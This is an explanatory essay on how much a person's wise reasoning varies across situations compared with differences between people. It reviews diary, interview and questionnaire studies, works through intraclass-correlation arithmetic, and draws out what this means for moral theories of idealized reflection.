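# How Wise Reasoning Varies Within a Person, and What That Implies for Idealized Reflection

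## What wise reasoning is and how its variation is measured

In psychology, wise reasoning is a way of thinking about hard situations, especially those that involve other people. Someone who reasons wisely remembers the limits of their knowledge, expects that things may change, takes other people's points of view seriously and looks for a solution that most of the people involved could accept. Psychologists long treated this as an ability that some people have more of than others. Many now also study how much it varies in the same person from one situation to the next.

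The same person can reason wisely in one situation and poorly in another. For example, a manager might settle a dispute between two colleagues by hearing both of them out, admitting that she missed how it started, and finding an arrangement that both accept. When her son comes home two hours late that evening, she might assume she knows why, talk over his explanation, and end up in a quarrel. Glück (2020) describes a similar contrast in herself in *The Important Difference Between Psychologists' Labs and Real Life*. After more than twenty years of research on wisdom, she can answer a stranger's life problem in a way that would probably score as wise. But in family conflicts, pointless meetings and encounters with difficult students, she yells, slams doors and curses, or at least would like to.

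The manager's good afternoon and bad evening raise the question of whether wisdom is a property of people or of occasions. In everyday speech, we usually call people wise. Grossmann, Dorfman and Oakes (2020), in *Wisdom is a social-ecological rather than person-centric phenomenon*, think psychologists have followed that habit too far, because wise reasoning varies so much with culture, region, economic position and situation. Grossmann and Brienza (2018), in *The Strengths of Wisdom Provide Unique Contributions to Improved Leadership, Sustainability, Inequality*, give the example of King Solomon, who was famous for both his judgment and the folly of his private life. They add that one person's scores over several days vary at least as much as average scores vary between people. They also accept that wise judgment has a stable, personal component. The dispute is therefore about how much wise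 reasoning depends on the person and how much on the situation, and settling it requires a definition and a measure.

### The four features

Grossmann and Brienza discuss a letter to the advice columnist Abigail Van Buren. A woman writes that around election time, her husband shows political news clips to friends who visit. She believes they watch out of politeness, and she leaves the room when he starts. She has asked him to stop, but he refuses, and she asks how she can persuade him.

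Intellectual humility means recognizing and owning the limits of what one knows. The wife would begin by admitting that she may not understand her husband's motives or the political issues he cares about. She would recognize uncertainty and change by considering that the habit may be temporary, since he has behaved differently before and may do so again. She would attend to others' perspectives by reconsidering what the friends' politeness means, which she has so far only guessed. The fourth feature is a search for compromise or integration, such as an evening that leaves some room for her husband's enthusiasm and some for guests who came to talk about other things.

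Two people could both reason wisely about the letter and give the wife different advice. Grossmann and Brienza contrast wise reasoning with the approach of a clever but self-focused person, who might collect evidence for the request and list every time the husband offended. Even if the list were accurate and the logic sound, the husband would probably resist.

Researchers call the shared core of the four features "perspectival metacognition". Metacognition is awareness and control of one's own thinking, and "perspectival" means that the thinker also moves between viewpoints. In *Navigating the Unknown*, Grossmann and Weststrate define perspectival metacognition as the capacity to recognize the limits of one's knowledge, coordinate viewpoints, and track uncertainty and change.

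Researchers disagree about how closely the features of wise reasoning are related. Smith, Dorfman and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom Reconsidered*, followed 499 North American adults for a year and found that a model of four distinct, interacting features fitted the data better than a model with one underlying quality. A single wise-reasoning score is therefore best read as a summary of habits that often occur together. Such a score also leaves out part of what people mean by wisdom. Glück agrees that perspectival metacognition and a moral grounding are central to wisdom, but she argues that behaving wisely in a heated, real-life conflict also takes empathy and control of one's emotions.

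### Collecting the scores

Psychologists measure wise reasoning in three main ways. They have trained coders rate what people say about a dilemma, give people a questionnaire about what they are usually like, or ask people to report how they thought during one specific event.

*Wisdom in Context* (Grossmann, 2017) illustrates the coding method with another advice-column letter, about a woman who orders a headstone for her parents without consulting her two brothers and then expects them to pay their share. Participants think aloud about what will happen next, why it will happen that way and what should be done. In *A Heart and A Mind* (Grossmann, Sahdra and Ciarrochi, 2016), two coders who knew neither the hypothesis nor the experimental condition scored responses for each feature from 0 ("not at all") to 2 ("a great deal"). The method uses what people actually say, but it is slow and expensive.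 Glück objects that reasoning about a fictitious person's problem shows what someone is capable of, which may differ from what they do when the problem is their own.

A general questionnaire is much easier to administer. A typical item, from Monika Ardelt's Three-Dimensional Wisdom Scale, reads "I always try to look at all sides of a problem". Respondents may be tempted to flatter themselves, and the questionnaire gives only one score per person, so it cannot show how someone's reasoning varies from day to day.

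For the third method, Brienza, Kung and colleagues, in *Wisdom, Bias, and Balance*, built the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale. It has 21 statements about what the person did while a particular conflict was unfolding, such as "Made an effort to take the other person's perspective", and people rate each from 1 to 5. Before they see the statements they go through event reconstruction, a guided recall of one episode. They pick a single recent conflict, leaving aside any long-running problem, and answer questions about where they were, when it happened, how it unfolded and what they thought and felt. The questions stay with how and avoid why, because concrete details help people relive an episode, whereas a request for a general self-portrait makes them condense years of experience into one verdict. (The manager's good afternoon at the office, incidentally, is no guide to the usual pattern: people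 in these samples reported wiser reasoning about conflicts with friends than about conflicts at work.)

One such report covers a single occasion, so researchers need several from the same person to see variation. In a diary study, people report once a day on an event from that day or the day before. *Wise reasoning in the face of everyday life challenges* (Grossmann, Gerlach and Denissen, 2016) is the starting point for much of the later discussion. In that study, according to The Psychologist, 152 adults in Germany received an email on each of nine days asking them to recall a negative experience from the day before. In experience sampling, people answer a few questions repeatedly, often several times a day, and closer to the events, so their memories have less time to change. But the surveys interrupt people, who are unlikely to answer one in the middle of a quarrel.

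Event reconstruction can also cover several occasions in one sitting. Rudnev, Rodriguez de la Rosa and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring intellectual humility through situated behavior*, used it in 136 rural Honduran villages and with online samples in the United States. Each participant recalled three recent disagreements: one of their own choosing, one in which they had been wrong and one in which they had been right. For each disagreement, the researchers asked about six behaviors. They asked first whether the person had done each one and then how much, because people in the early Honduran interviews had trouble with numerical scales. This method avoids weeks of waiting, but it relies on memory, and some of the variation comes from the design because the researchers deliberately asked for different kinds of episodes.

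### Splitting a score into person and occasion

Two terms keep the discussion straight. A state is how wisely a person reasons on one occasion. A trait is what is stable about that person's wise reasoning, and researchers usually measure it as an average over many occasions. The simplest model that contains both has three parts:

score = group average + person's deviation + occasion's deviation

The person's deviation is the difference between their long-run average and the group's. The occasion's deviation is the difference between their score on one day and their own long-run average. It includes the effects of everything specific to that day, such as who the other party was, how tired the person felt and any measurement error.

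Each deviation has a variance, which is the average squared size of the deviation. Between-person variance is the spread of people's averages around the group average. Within-person variance is the spread of one person's scores around that person's own average, usually pooled over everyone in the study. The intraclass correlation puts the two together:

intraclass correlation = between-person variance / (between-person variance + within-person variance)

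An invented example shows the arithmetic. Three people rate their reasoning on four days, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| | Day 1 | Day 2 | Day 3 | Day 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| Carla | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

The group average is 3. Carla usually scores one point above it, but on day 3 she scored two points below her usual score, which gives 3 + 1 − 2 = 2. Someone who met the three only on day 3 would have judged Ben the wisest and Ana and Carla equally wise.

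Within-person variance measures how far each person's scores spread around their own average. Ana's scores differ from her average by −1, +2, 0 and −1. The squares of these differences add up to 6, and dividing by 3 gives 2. The divisor is one fewer than the number of days, which is the usual correction when the average comes from the same data. Ben's and Carla's scores also give 2, so the within-person variance is 2.

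The three people's averages, 2, 3 and 4, have a variance of 1 by the same method. But with only four days per person, a run of good or bad days would push the averages apart even if all three people were equally wise in the long run. This day-to-day variation contributes a quarter of the within-person variance to the variance of the averages, here 2/4 = 0.5. Subtracting that leaves a between-person variance of 0.5, so the intraclass correlation is 0.5 / (0.5 + 2) = .20. One fifth of the variance lies between people and the rest within them. Skipping the subtraction would have given .33 and overstated the differences between the three people.

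Three people are far too few for a real estimate, but the result is realistic. Rudnev and colleagues found that 74 to 81 percent of the variance in intellectual humility lay within persons, which means an intraclass correlation of .19 to .26.

An intraclass correlation of 1 would mean that each person scored the same on every occasion and differed only from other people. At 0, everyone would have the same long-run average, and scores would vary only from day to day. The intraclass correlation is also the correlation researchers should expect between scores if they test a large group on two randomly chosen days. A person's two scores would have only that person's long-run average in common, so the correlation would equal the share of the variance that comes from differences between people's long-run averages.

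The intraclass correlation is a ratio, so it can be low because people change a great deal from day to day or because the researchers recruited people who resemble one another. An average, meanwhile, does not show how a person's scores are distributed. Someone who scores 3 every day can have the same average as someone who swings between 1 and 5, though few would call them equally wise. Grossmann and Brienza therefore favor defining a trait as the whole distribution of a person's states together with that person's typical reactions to particular kinds of situation.

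### Why an average is more reliable than a single day

With an intraclass correlation of .20, one day reveals little about a person. Several days reveal more, because good and bad days partly cancel while the person's deviation stays put. If a researcher averages k occasions, the between-person variance keeps its size and the within-person variance shrinks to 1/k of what it was. Writing r for the intraclass correlation of single occasions, the share of variance in the averages that reflects real differences between people is

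reliability = k*r / (1 + (k − 1)*r)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. For r = .20 and the nine days of a diary study, it gives 1.8 / 2.6, or about .69. If the same people kept the diary for another nine days, their two sets of averages should correlate at about that level. Four days give .50, which agrees with the table, where the correction left half of the variance of 1 among the averages. Reaching .90 would take 36 days.

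The formula assumes that the occasions are comparable and that one day's deviation doesn't affect the next. A long quarrel breaks the second assumption, so nine days of it contain less information than nine separate events would. Averaging over enough occasions can measure a real trait even when most of the variation lies between occasions, but it doesn't make single days predictable. A researcher who knew Carla's long-run average exactly would still face the full within-person variance of 2 when predicting how she will reason tomorrow.

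### The bearing on idealized reflection

Some theories in moral philosophy define what is good, or what a person really values, as what people would conclude through idealized reflection, meaning deliberation under better conditions than they ever have in practice. Such a theory has to specify who reflects and in what condition. It could select people for their wisdom. It could amplify those people by giving them more time, information or reasoning power, or by giving their conclusions more weight. Or it could induce wise reasoning by arranging the conditions so that whoever reflects is in a wise state. The two variances matter directly to this choice. If nearly all the variation lay between people, the theory would mainly need to find the right people. If much of it lies within them, a theory that selects Carla must also specify whether it wants her as she was on day 1 or on day 3.

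## The case that wise reasoning depends mainly on the situation

Igor Grossmann, a psychologist at the University of Waterloo, has made the fullest case that wise reasoning depends mainly on people's circumstances. He and two colleagues call wisdom "social-ecological", meaning that a person's surroundings, from the national culture to the people in the room, play a large part in producing it. They argue that psychologists went wrong by starting from the wise person. These psychologists collected the life stories of people known for wisdom, or used questionnaires that mention no situation, and treated whatever changed from one occasion to the next as noise.

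Grossmann and colleagues think psychologists lost sight of practical wisdom by measuring it apart from particular situations. In the tradition that goes back to Aristotle, practical wisdom is excellence in deliberating about what to do in a particular, complicated social situation. A person shows it by noticing what a specific quarrel or decision calls for, so a measure that omits the details of the situation misses most of what the person had to notice.

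### Surroundings, large and small

Culture is the broadest part of a person's situation. American elementary school textbooks present people as unique and independent, while Japanese ones present them as members of a group and encourage pupils to consider other people's perspectives. *Wise reasoning*, by Oakes, Brienza and colleagues, describes a study in which adults from the American Midwest and the Tokyo area read newspaper stories about conflicts and thought aloud about what would happen next. Younger and middle-aged Japanese adults reasoned more wisely than Americans of the same age, even after the researchers controlled for cognitive ability, occupational prestige and the length of the answers.

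Having more money seems to make people reason less wisely. In a survey of more than two thousand Americans, people with more education and income reported less wise reasoning about their recent conflicts, and so did people in richer states. Grossmann and colleagues suggest that people with few resources depend more on those around them, and so have a greater need to get along with them. Another result fits this explanation. When coders rated how adults reasoned aloud about problems between individuals, people with a high school education scored higher than people with a college education. Education made little difference on conflicts between social groups, which matter less for getting by day to day.

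Such findings support the social-ecological view, but they aren't evidence that one person's wisdom varies from day to day. If a researcher pools people from Tokyo and Chicago, the gap between the two cities' averages adds to the between-person variance, which raises the intraclass correlation. The view therefore makes two separate claims: that the surroundings of a lifetime shape how wisely someone usually reasons, and that the surroundings of the moment shape how wisely they reason now. The first could be true even of someone who reasons wisely every day. The second matters more to a theory of idealized reflection, because such a theory can specify the conditions in which people deliberate but can't change where they grew up.

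How wisely people reason can depend on the match between the person and the problem. The psychologists Thomas and Kunzmann found in 2014 that younger German adults reasoned more wisely than older ones about marital conflict, but the two groups did equally well when the problem was a phone call from a suicidal friend. The younger adults reported more severe marital conflicts of their own and more willingness to engage with them, which helped explain their advantage.

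Wise reasoning also varies with small details of an encounter. People report wiser reasoning when the other party has a higher status than they do, and men report wiser reasoning when the other party is a woman. Grossmann likens this to a 1973 experiment in which seminary students on their way to another building passed a stranger who needed help. Students in a hurry helped less. Neither their general outlook nor having just prepared a talk on the parable of the Good Samaritan made a difference to whether they stopped.

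### Nine days of everyday trouble

To test whether wise reasoning depends on the situation, researchers have to measure the same people repeatedly. Grossmann and colleagues did this in a 2016 German diary study, which followed 152 people with an average age of 27 for nine days. (Progress Focused's blog post *Everyday wisdom is not stable* (2016) mistakenly gives the length as nine months.) According to Jarrett's *Wisdom is more of a state than a trait* (2016), most of the bad experiences participants described were arguments or disputes, and others involved stress at work or minor annoyances.

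Participants described the day's experience and how they had responded to it, then answered questions about three facets of wise reasoning. The first was intellectual humility, for example whether they had realized that they couldn't be sure what the incident would lead to. The second was self-transcendence, or looking at the situation from outside one's own position. The third combined considering others' perspectives and searching for compromise.

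Scores on any two days correlated about .20 on average. Each person's average across odd days correlated .48 with their average across even days, close to what the formulas for averaging would predict from .20. Defenders of a wisdom trait count the .48 in their favor. The researchers also plotted how much people's daily scores varied around their own averages, alongside how much those averages differed between people. In a review of the evidence, Grossmann wrote that the plot showed "at least as much, if not more" variability within people as between them. The same held for each of the three facets taken alone.

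That wording is worth keeping because it is more careful than much of what others have written about the study. A correlation of .20 implies that about four fifths of the variance lies within people, and Oakes and colleagues give a range of 66 to 94 percent. But these percentages include the effect of careless answers. The study itself also caused some of the variation. Jarrett reports that scores rose over the nine days, with self-transcendence rising most, probably because keeping the diary made people reflect.

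Even with these reservations, the result implies that someone who usually reasons less wisely than another person will still reason more wisely fairly often. The Association for Psychological Science's *Cultivating Wisdom at Work* gives the example of an office intern who, in the right circumstances, makes a wiser decision than a senior supervisor. Suppose the supervisor's long-run average is one standard deviation above the group's and the intern's is one below. (The standard deviation here is the square root of the variance between people.) If scores follow a bell curve and the intraclass correlation is .20, the intern will still score higher on about one day in four. In a University of Waterloo news release, Grossmann warned against judging how wise people are in their private lives from how they teach in a classroom, or the reverse.

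#### Company and solitude

The presence of other people had the clearest situational effect in the diary. Participants reported wiser reasoning when they were with co-workers or people close to them than when they were alone, and more intellectual humility about troubles that involved others than about those that didn't.

Grossmann offers two explanations. Being with other people may improve reasoning by drawing attention away from the self. Or situations involving other people may call for more wisdom. Someone alone with a flat tire has nobody's perspective to consider and nothing to compromise about, so a low score that day is no sign of poor reasoning. An Aristotelian would even expect a perfectly wise person's scores to rise and fall with the demands of the day. To the extent that these demands explain the variation, the diary shows people adjusting sensibly to their circumstances rather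 than reasoning well on some days and badly on others.

#### What a wise day was good for

On days when participants reasoned more wisely than usual, they were more likely to see the event as part of a bigger picture. They felt better on balance, reported more complex mixtures of emotion, and reacted less strongly. They also tried less to push thoughts away, were more willing to forgive, and more often rethought the meaning of what had happened, which psychologists call reappraisal. High nine-day averages for wise reasoning were linked to far fewer of these benefits. Grossmann and colleagues found links only with emotional complexity and reappraisal.

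Jarrett takes this to mean that being generally wise helps little in a situation you handle unwisely. The contrast does support the situational view, but less strongly than it appears to. Participants reported their reasoning and feelings in the same diary entry, after the event, so those who had since calmed down may have remembered both more favorably. There was also more data for detecting links within people (up to 1,368 diary entries) than between people (152 averages), so some of the missing between-person links may simply have been harder to detect.

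### Calm people, different problems

Research in which raters judge interview transcripts suggests that not all this variation comes from the mess of daily life and people's hasty reports about it. If it all did, a theory of idealized reflection could ignore it, because the theory would have people deliberate calmly and at length.

Judith Glück's team used newspapers and radio to ask the public in the Austrian province of Carinthia to nominate particularly wise people, excluding anyone who nominated themselves. The team interviewed the nominees and a comparison group of similar age twice, on different days, once about a past conflict and once about another difficult event in their lives. Ratings of different aspects of wisdom had a correlation of .70 within a single interview, but the correlation between the nominees' two interviews was only .30.

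This is strong evidence for the situational view, because the scores came from trained raters and the nominees were people whom others considered unusually wise. The nominees may have resembled one another more than a random sample would, which would push the correlation down. Still, *More on the MORE Life Experience Model*, by Glück and her co-authors, states that people vary in how wisely they reflect on past experiences as well as in how wisely they act, and nobody in these interviews was in the middle of a quarrel. *The Wisdom Researchers and the Elephant*, by Glück and Weststrate (2022), also lists among the evidence for variability that even people with low wisdom scores can recall acting wisely.

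In 1997 Ursula Staudinger, David Lopez and Paul Baltes held even more constant by having everyone think aloud about the same three fictitious problems: a suicide, a family problem and the meaning of life. They also took 33 measures of how the participants differed. Grossmann reports that 26 to 56 percent of the variance in the score for a problem was specific to that problem, meaning that neither the 33 measures nor the scores on the other two problems accounted for it. The scores on the other two problems accounted for 7 to 25 percent.

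The person's contribution was larger than the 7 to 25 percent, because the rest of the variance overlapped with the 33 measures, and such measures mostly describe lasting characteristics of the person. Grossmann adds two cautions. The scores mixed knowledge about life with ways of thinking, so they don't show how stable wise reasoning is by itself. The same coders also rated each participant on all three problems, so a good impression from one answer could have carried over to the next and made people look more consistent than they were. The study is best taken as evidence that the problem matters a good deal even in a laboratory, but not that it matters more than the person.

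### Intellectual humility among students

The German diary measured intellectual humility with only three questions, none of which asked directly whether people had admitted the limits of what they knew. In *Situation-Based Contingencies Underlying Wisdom-Content Manifestations* (2018), Zachry, Phan and colleagues built a longer scale for intellectual humility alone, with statements such as "I was open to constructive criticisms of my ideas" and "I searched actively for reasons why my beliefs might be wrong".

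The participants were psychology students aged 18 to 22 at a small private university in the southern United States. Twice a day for 21 days they received a link to a survey, which began by asking whether they had been in a challenging situation with another person, such as a disagreement or a problem to solve, within the past 60 minutes. If so, they filled in the humility scale and answered questions about the other person. If not, they answered different questions. This short window left little time for memories to change, but it also cost the researchers most of their data. Of 3,045 completed surveys, only 833 concerned a suitable situation. The main analysis used 823 reports from 113 students, about seven each. (The article's table prints these two numbers under each other's labels.)

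The between-person variance was 0.25 and the within-person variance 0.36, so the intraclass correlation was 0.25 / 0.61, or .41. The within-person variance was again larger, but by a much smaller margin than in the German diary.

Zachry and colleagues then looked for features of the situation associated with humility. Students reported less humility the more they saw the encounter as a disagreement. The coefficient was −0.10, so humility was about 0.4 points lower at the top of the five-point disagreement scale than at the bottom, or two thirds of the within-person standard deviation of 0.6. Students reported more humility the more moral they thought the other person was (coefficient 0.07). The coefficients for seeing the other person as intelligent or knowledgeable were about as large but statistically uncertain, and whether the person seemed likeable or reasonable made almost no difference.

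The researchers had predicted the two clear effects because they theorized that people admit their limits when they don't feel a need to defend themselves. The result for disagreement, however, depends on how the researchers scored it. In a pilot study, 1 meant that the situation was definitely a disagreement and 5 that it definitely wasn't. On that scale, a negative coefficient would mean the opposite of the stated result. The article doesn't give the main study's scoring, but it describes the direction of the effect in words several times, so the researchers had probably reversed the scale.

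All six features together probably explained only about 14 percent of the variance within people, which fell from 0.36 to 0.31 when they were included. This assumes that two labels in the results are reversed, as they appear to be. The researchers report a remaining variance of 0.23 within people and 0.31 between them, but it is implausible that adding information about the situation raised the variance between people from 0.25 to 0.31. If the labels are correct as printed, the features explained 36 percent of the variance within people.

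This leaves a gap in the situational argument, because wise reasoning can vary from one occasion to the next for reasons other than the situation. The other 86 percent could reflect features of the situation that nobody asked about, such as how much was at stake. It could also reflect sleep, passing moods, mistakes in answering, or reactions too particular to one person for any general description of situations to capture.

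### How the estimates compare

Oakes and colleagues also report that when Brienza and colleagues used the Situated Wise Reasoning Scale to ask people about several distinct conflicts, their scores correlated .31 from one conflict to another.

| Study | Occasions compared | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Grossmann and colleagues | bad experiences on different days | .20 |
| Rudnev and colleagues | three recalled disagreements | .19 to .26 |
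| Glück's team | two interviews about past events | .30 |
| Brienza and colleagues | distinct recent conflicts | .31 |
| Zachry and colleagues | challenging encounters in the past hour | .41 |

On these figures, roughly 60 to 80 percent of the variance lies within people. The situational view may explain this range, because people should look more consistent when their situations are more alike. The German diary covered everything from quarrels to solitary annoyances, while the American students reported only challenging encounters with someone else. The study in Honduras and the United States counts against this explanation, since it covered only disagreements and still produced some of the lowest values for consistency. But by design, its participants described different kinds of disagreement, and being right may feel very different from being wrong.

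Researchers have also begun to use such diaries to study related qualities. In *Character strength traits, states, and emotional well-being*, Wagner and Gander (2024) followed 199 German-speaking adults for two weeks and measured their character strengths, which are positively valued traits, once at the start and then every day. The initial measure agreed well with the daily reports. People's general descriptions of themselves can evidently be useful even when the quality they describe varies from day to day.

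### A year of adversity

Nine days is too short for most people to lose a job, fall ill or fall out with a relative for good. Smith and colleagues had 499 participants reconstruct adverse experiences repeatedly over a year and report how much they had used each of the four features. *None the wiser* (Dorfman, Moscovitch and colleagues, 2022), an earlier article, drew on a study of the same size and apparently the same people. According to PsyPost's *Longitudinal study examines the effects of adversity on wise reasoning* (2022), there were four rounds about two and a half months apart, and in each one people described the most significant adverse event of the previous two months. The researchers distinguished social conflicts, economic setbacks and health concerns, so the same person might describe a family feud in one round and a lost job in another.

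People's use of the four features varied across these situations, and so did their sense of how relevant each feature was. Both were less stable over time than people's personality traits or well-being. The low correlation between days in the diaries doesn't distinguish wise reasoning from ordinary traits such as extraversion, because the psychologist William Fleeson had already found that those traits also vary more within people than between them. Being less stable than personality would distinguish it, if the comparison is fair. But in personality questionnaires, people usually describe what they are like in general, and a summary of many years will naturally change less than a report on one event. If Smith and colleagues measured personality that way, part of the difference in stability comes from the questions.

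#### One quality or four

Two kinds of model could explain why the four features tend to occur together. In a latent-factor model, a single hidden quality produces all of them, much as one infection can produce both a fever and a cough without either causing the other. In a network model, the features influence one another directly, without a hidden quality. For example, a woman who admits that she doesn't know why her brother is angry may ask him, learn how the dispute looks from his side, and only then see a compromise.

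Among models of the four features, a network model fitted the year-long data best. Brienza and colleagues had earlier analyzed 4,463 people's reports about interpersonal conflicts and found that, among the models they tried, one with a single overarching factor fitted best. Better fit alone can't settle the matter, because a network with enough links can produce the same effects as a common factor. But if Smith and colleagues are right, situations don't raise or lower a single underlying factor. The same circumstances could make someone humbler without making them more willing to compromise.

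#### Patterns between people and within them

Smith and colleagues tested whether patterns that hold between people also hold within each person, and found that the two differed. Research on wisdom commonly assumes that they match. Under that assumption, if humble people are usually good at finding compromises, a person should find compromises more easily on days when they are humbler.

An invented example shows how that can happen. Three people each report on three conflicts. Each cell lists the score for intellectual humility, then the score for the search for compromise.

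| | Conflict 1 | Conflict 2 | Conflict 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 1, 3 | 2, 2 | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |
| Eli | 2, 4 | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 |
| Farid | 3, 5 | 4, 4 | 5, 3 | 4, 4 |

The averages in the last column rise together, so the correlation between people is +1. Farid, for example, is the humblest of the three and also searches hardest for compromise. Within each row the correlation is −1, because whenever one score goes up by a point, the other goes down by a point. There could be a sensible reason for this, such as Eli proposing a deal when he understands a conflict well and holding back to ask questions when he doesn't. A researcher who pooled all nine pairs of scores would get a correlation of 0 and might conclude that the two features were unrelated.

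Statisticians call it an ecological fallacy to infer what happens within individuals from a pattern among averages. Someone who knew only the last column might advise Eli to be humbler in his next conflict, wrongly expecting that this would make it easier for him to find a compromise. The German diary showed a similar split, with forgiveness associated with wiser reasoning on a given day but not with a higher average. For theories of idealized reflection, this means we can't assume that cultivating the qualities that distinguish wise people will get a given person to reason wisely.

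Smith and colleagues also followed people from one round to the next. Participants who reported more self-distancing (thinking about one's own situation as an outside observer would) and more distress than was usual for them also reported more use of the wise-reasoning features three months later. Social support and people's appraisals of the event showed no such pattern. Because the finding concerns departures from a person's own norm, it can't be explained by some people being wiser to begin with. It doesn't fit a purely situational account very well either. Most participants would have been describing a different event three months later, yet something about how they had responded to the earlier one had apparently stayed with them.

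## The case that some people are reliably wiser than others

When people call a friend wise, they usually expect her advice to be good over time. Psychologists and philosophers defend this expectation in a strong and a moderate form. According to the strong version, wisdom is a settled quality that explains why a person acts well when others don't. According to the moderate version, people differ in wisdom, but the difference lies in how their good and bad moments are distributed. The low correlation between days in the German diary is a problem for the strong version, whereas defenders of the moderate version start from such variation.

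### Wisdom as a kind of personality

Monika Ardelt, a sociologist at the University of Florida, developed her account partly in opposition to the Berlin Wisdom Paradigm. Paul Baltes and his colleagues treated wisdom as expert knowledge about life and measured it with fictitious problems, like the three in the 1997 study by Staudinger, Lopez and Baltes. According to Glück (2017), in *Measuring Wisdom*, Ardelt objected in 2004 that personality is the driving force of wisdom. On her account, everybody knows the proverbs about patience and forgiveness, but only people who have learned such truths from experience and act on them are wise.

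Ardelt describes the wise personality as having three dimensions. The reflective dimension is a willingness to look at events from several perspectives, including other people's view of oneself. The cognitive dimension is a deep desire to understand life, even when the truth is unflattering. The compassionate dimension is a caring concern for others. Ardelt counts as wise only people who are high in all three. If a third business partner in a row walked out on such a person, they would ask what they had contributed to all three break-ups, accept an embarrassing answer, and care how the break-ups affected the partners. Ardelt thinks reflection comes first, because people who see past their own excuses understand others better and become less self-centered.

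To measure these dimensions, Ardelt gathered 158 candidate statements, most of them from existing personality questionnaires. Five experts sorted them by dimension, and she tested the 90 on which at least four experts agreed. The final scale has 39 statements, many worded so that a wise person should disagree, such as "Ignorance is bliss". When people filled in the scale twice, ten months apart, their scores correlated at .85.

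That is far more stable than any of the diary results, but the two kinds of figure measure different things. People with a fixed and mistaken idea of themselves would also give the same answers ten months later. A better test is whether the scale predicts how wisely people talk about real events. *How to measure wisdom* (Glück, König and colleagues, 2013) reports a correlation of .26 between the scale and raters' judgments of how wisely people discussed a serious conflict from their past.

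A correlation of .26 is stronger than it looks, because no measure of a trait can predict a single occasion very well. If two interviews with the same person correlate about .30, as they did in Glück's research, even a perfect measure of the person's long-run average would correlate only .55 (the square root of .30) with one interview. Ardelt's scale reaches about half of that. It seems to measure a real difference between people, but not one that determines how wisely they will speak about a given conflict.

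The scale has also worked less well in some countries than in others. In an interview for Evidence-Based Wisdom's *Wisdom Profiles*, Ardelt recalled trying it with about a hundred people in China, India and Serbia. Some statements didn't work, and these differed by country. Translation could be the problem, or the three dimensions may not correlate in the same way everywhere.

### Practical wisdom as a disposition

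The strong version goes back to Aristotle's account of practical wisdom. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he argues that doing a just act isn't enough to make someone a just person. The person must also know what they are doing, choose the act for its own sake, and act from a firm and unchanging character. He also describes practical wisdom as a lasting state, which people can't forget the way they can forget a piece of reasoning.

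Aristotle also distinguishes practical wisdom from skill. A doctor who gives the wrong dose on purpose doesn't show a lack of medical skill, but a person who deliberately chooses the worse course of action does lack practical wisdom, because practical wisdom includes wanting the right things. Aristotle calls the mere ability to find the means to any goal, including a bad one, cleverness.

In *Phronesis (practical wisdom) as a type of contextual integrative thinking*, Kristjánsson, Fowers and colleagues (2021) use this point against a recent model in psychology ("phronesis" is Aristotle's word for practical wisdom). The "common wisdom model", which Grossmann, Ardelt and other researchers published in 2020, defines wisdom as perspectival metacognition with a moral grounding. Kristjánsson and colleagues argue that the model leaves the moral grounding vague and neglects emotion, so it can't explain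 why someone who sees all sides of a problem would go on to do the right thing. They note that an earlier generation of psychologists ran into the same difficulty when they found only a weak correlation between how advanced people's moral reasoning was and how those people acted.

On the Aristotelian account, moral emotions and a conception of a good life supply the missing motivation. Practical wisdom also settles conflicts between virtues. A woman whose friend asks her to keep quiet about an affair has to weigh loyalty against honesty, and being more loyal or more honest won't help her do that.

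This helps the strong version explain stability in a way that reasoning skill alone doesn't. What people care about probably changes more slowly than how well they concentrate, so someone who cares about treating an opponent fairly has a reason to calm down and think again after a bad start. If so, diary studies that measure only reasoning may miss the steadiest part of wisdom. This is a conjecture, though, and Kristjánsson and colleagues call their article an interim report and propose ways to test whether practical wisdom explains more than the common model does.

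### People whom others call wise

If some people are reliably wiser, those around them should notice. Baltes, Ursula Staudinger and colleagues tested this in 1995 in *People nominated as wise*. They gave two of the Berlin problems to distinguished people whom others had named as wise, to older clinical psychologists, and to highly educated younger and older adults. Psychologists had scored highest in earlier studies, possibly because the problems rewarded professional training. The older nominees did as well as the psychologists. They stood out on the problem about an existential crisis and in recognizing that people hold different values.

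In Glück's Austrian study, 47 of the 82 nominees agreed to take part. They scored higher than the 123 people in the comparison group on Ardelt's scale, two other questionnaires and a Berlin problem. The differences were moderate. If the scores follow bell curves, a randomly chosen nominee would outscore a randomly chosen member of the comparison group about 65 to 74 percent of the time, depending on the measure. Nominees were also more likely to have a university degree (38 percent, compared with 13 percent of the others). When Glück and colleagues allowed for education and vocabulary, the differences on the questionnaires hardly changed, but the one on the Berlin problem became statistically uncertain.

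So reputations for wisdom contain some information, and would probably contain more if all the nominators had known their nominees well. Glück reports that people may nominate a near-stranger who once said something that changed the nominator's life. Such a nomination is evidence of one good state, but hardly any evidence of the trait.

#### The interviews two weeks apart

The strongest evidence against the strong version of this claim comes from Glück and her colleagues, who reported in 2015 that the correlation between the Austrian nominees' two interviews, held about two weeks apart, was only .30. Similarity among the nominees probably doesn't explain the low figure, because *More on the MORE Life Experience Model* reports a correlation of .31, apparently for all 94 people whose interviews the team transcribed, half of whom came from the comparison group.

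Defenders of the strong version can attribute part of this inconsistency to the ratings. Raters judging the same transcript agreed at only about .71, so the ratings of two interviews could hardly correlate above that even if every speaker were perfectly consistent. Dividing .31 by .71 gives about .44, a fairer estimate of the speakers' own consistency, though it still leaves a great deal of inconsistency to explain.

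The best reply is that wise people in Ardelt's or Aristotle's sense are rare. Ardelt requires high levels of all three dimensions, and Aristotle thought that few people acquire the virtues completely. If so, a correlation across 94 fairly ordinary people shows that ordinary people are inconsistent, which neither would deny. Even the nominees may not have been wise in this sense, since Glück notes that nominees generally score lower than one would expect of truly wise people.

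This reply makes the strong version consistent with the existing evidence, but it also implies that the people with the highest averages should have unusually few bad days. Researchers could test this by comparing how much individuals' scores vary among people with different averages, provided they account for the limited room to vary of someone who averages 4.8 on a five-point scale. Until someone does this, nobody knows whether such steady people exist in useful numbers, or how to recognize them.

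### Traits as distributions of states

Many people think a trait persists even when it rarely shows. In *Wisdom Once Gained Is Not Easily Lost*, a study of beliefs about wisdom and cognitive decline, some participants believed that a person with severe Alzheimer's disease can still be wise, because the person may act wisely in lucid moments.

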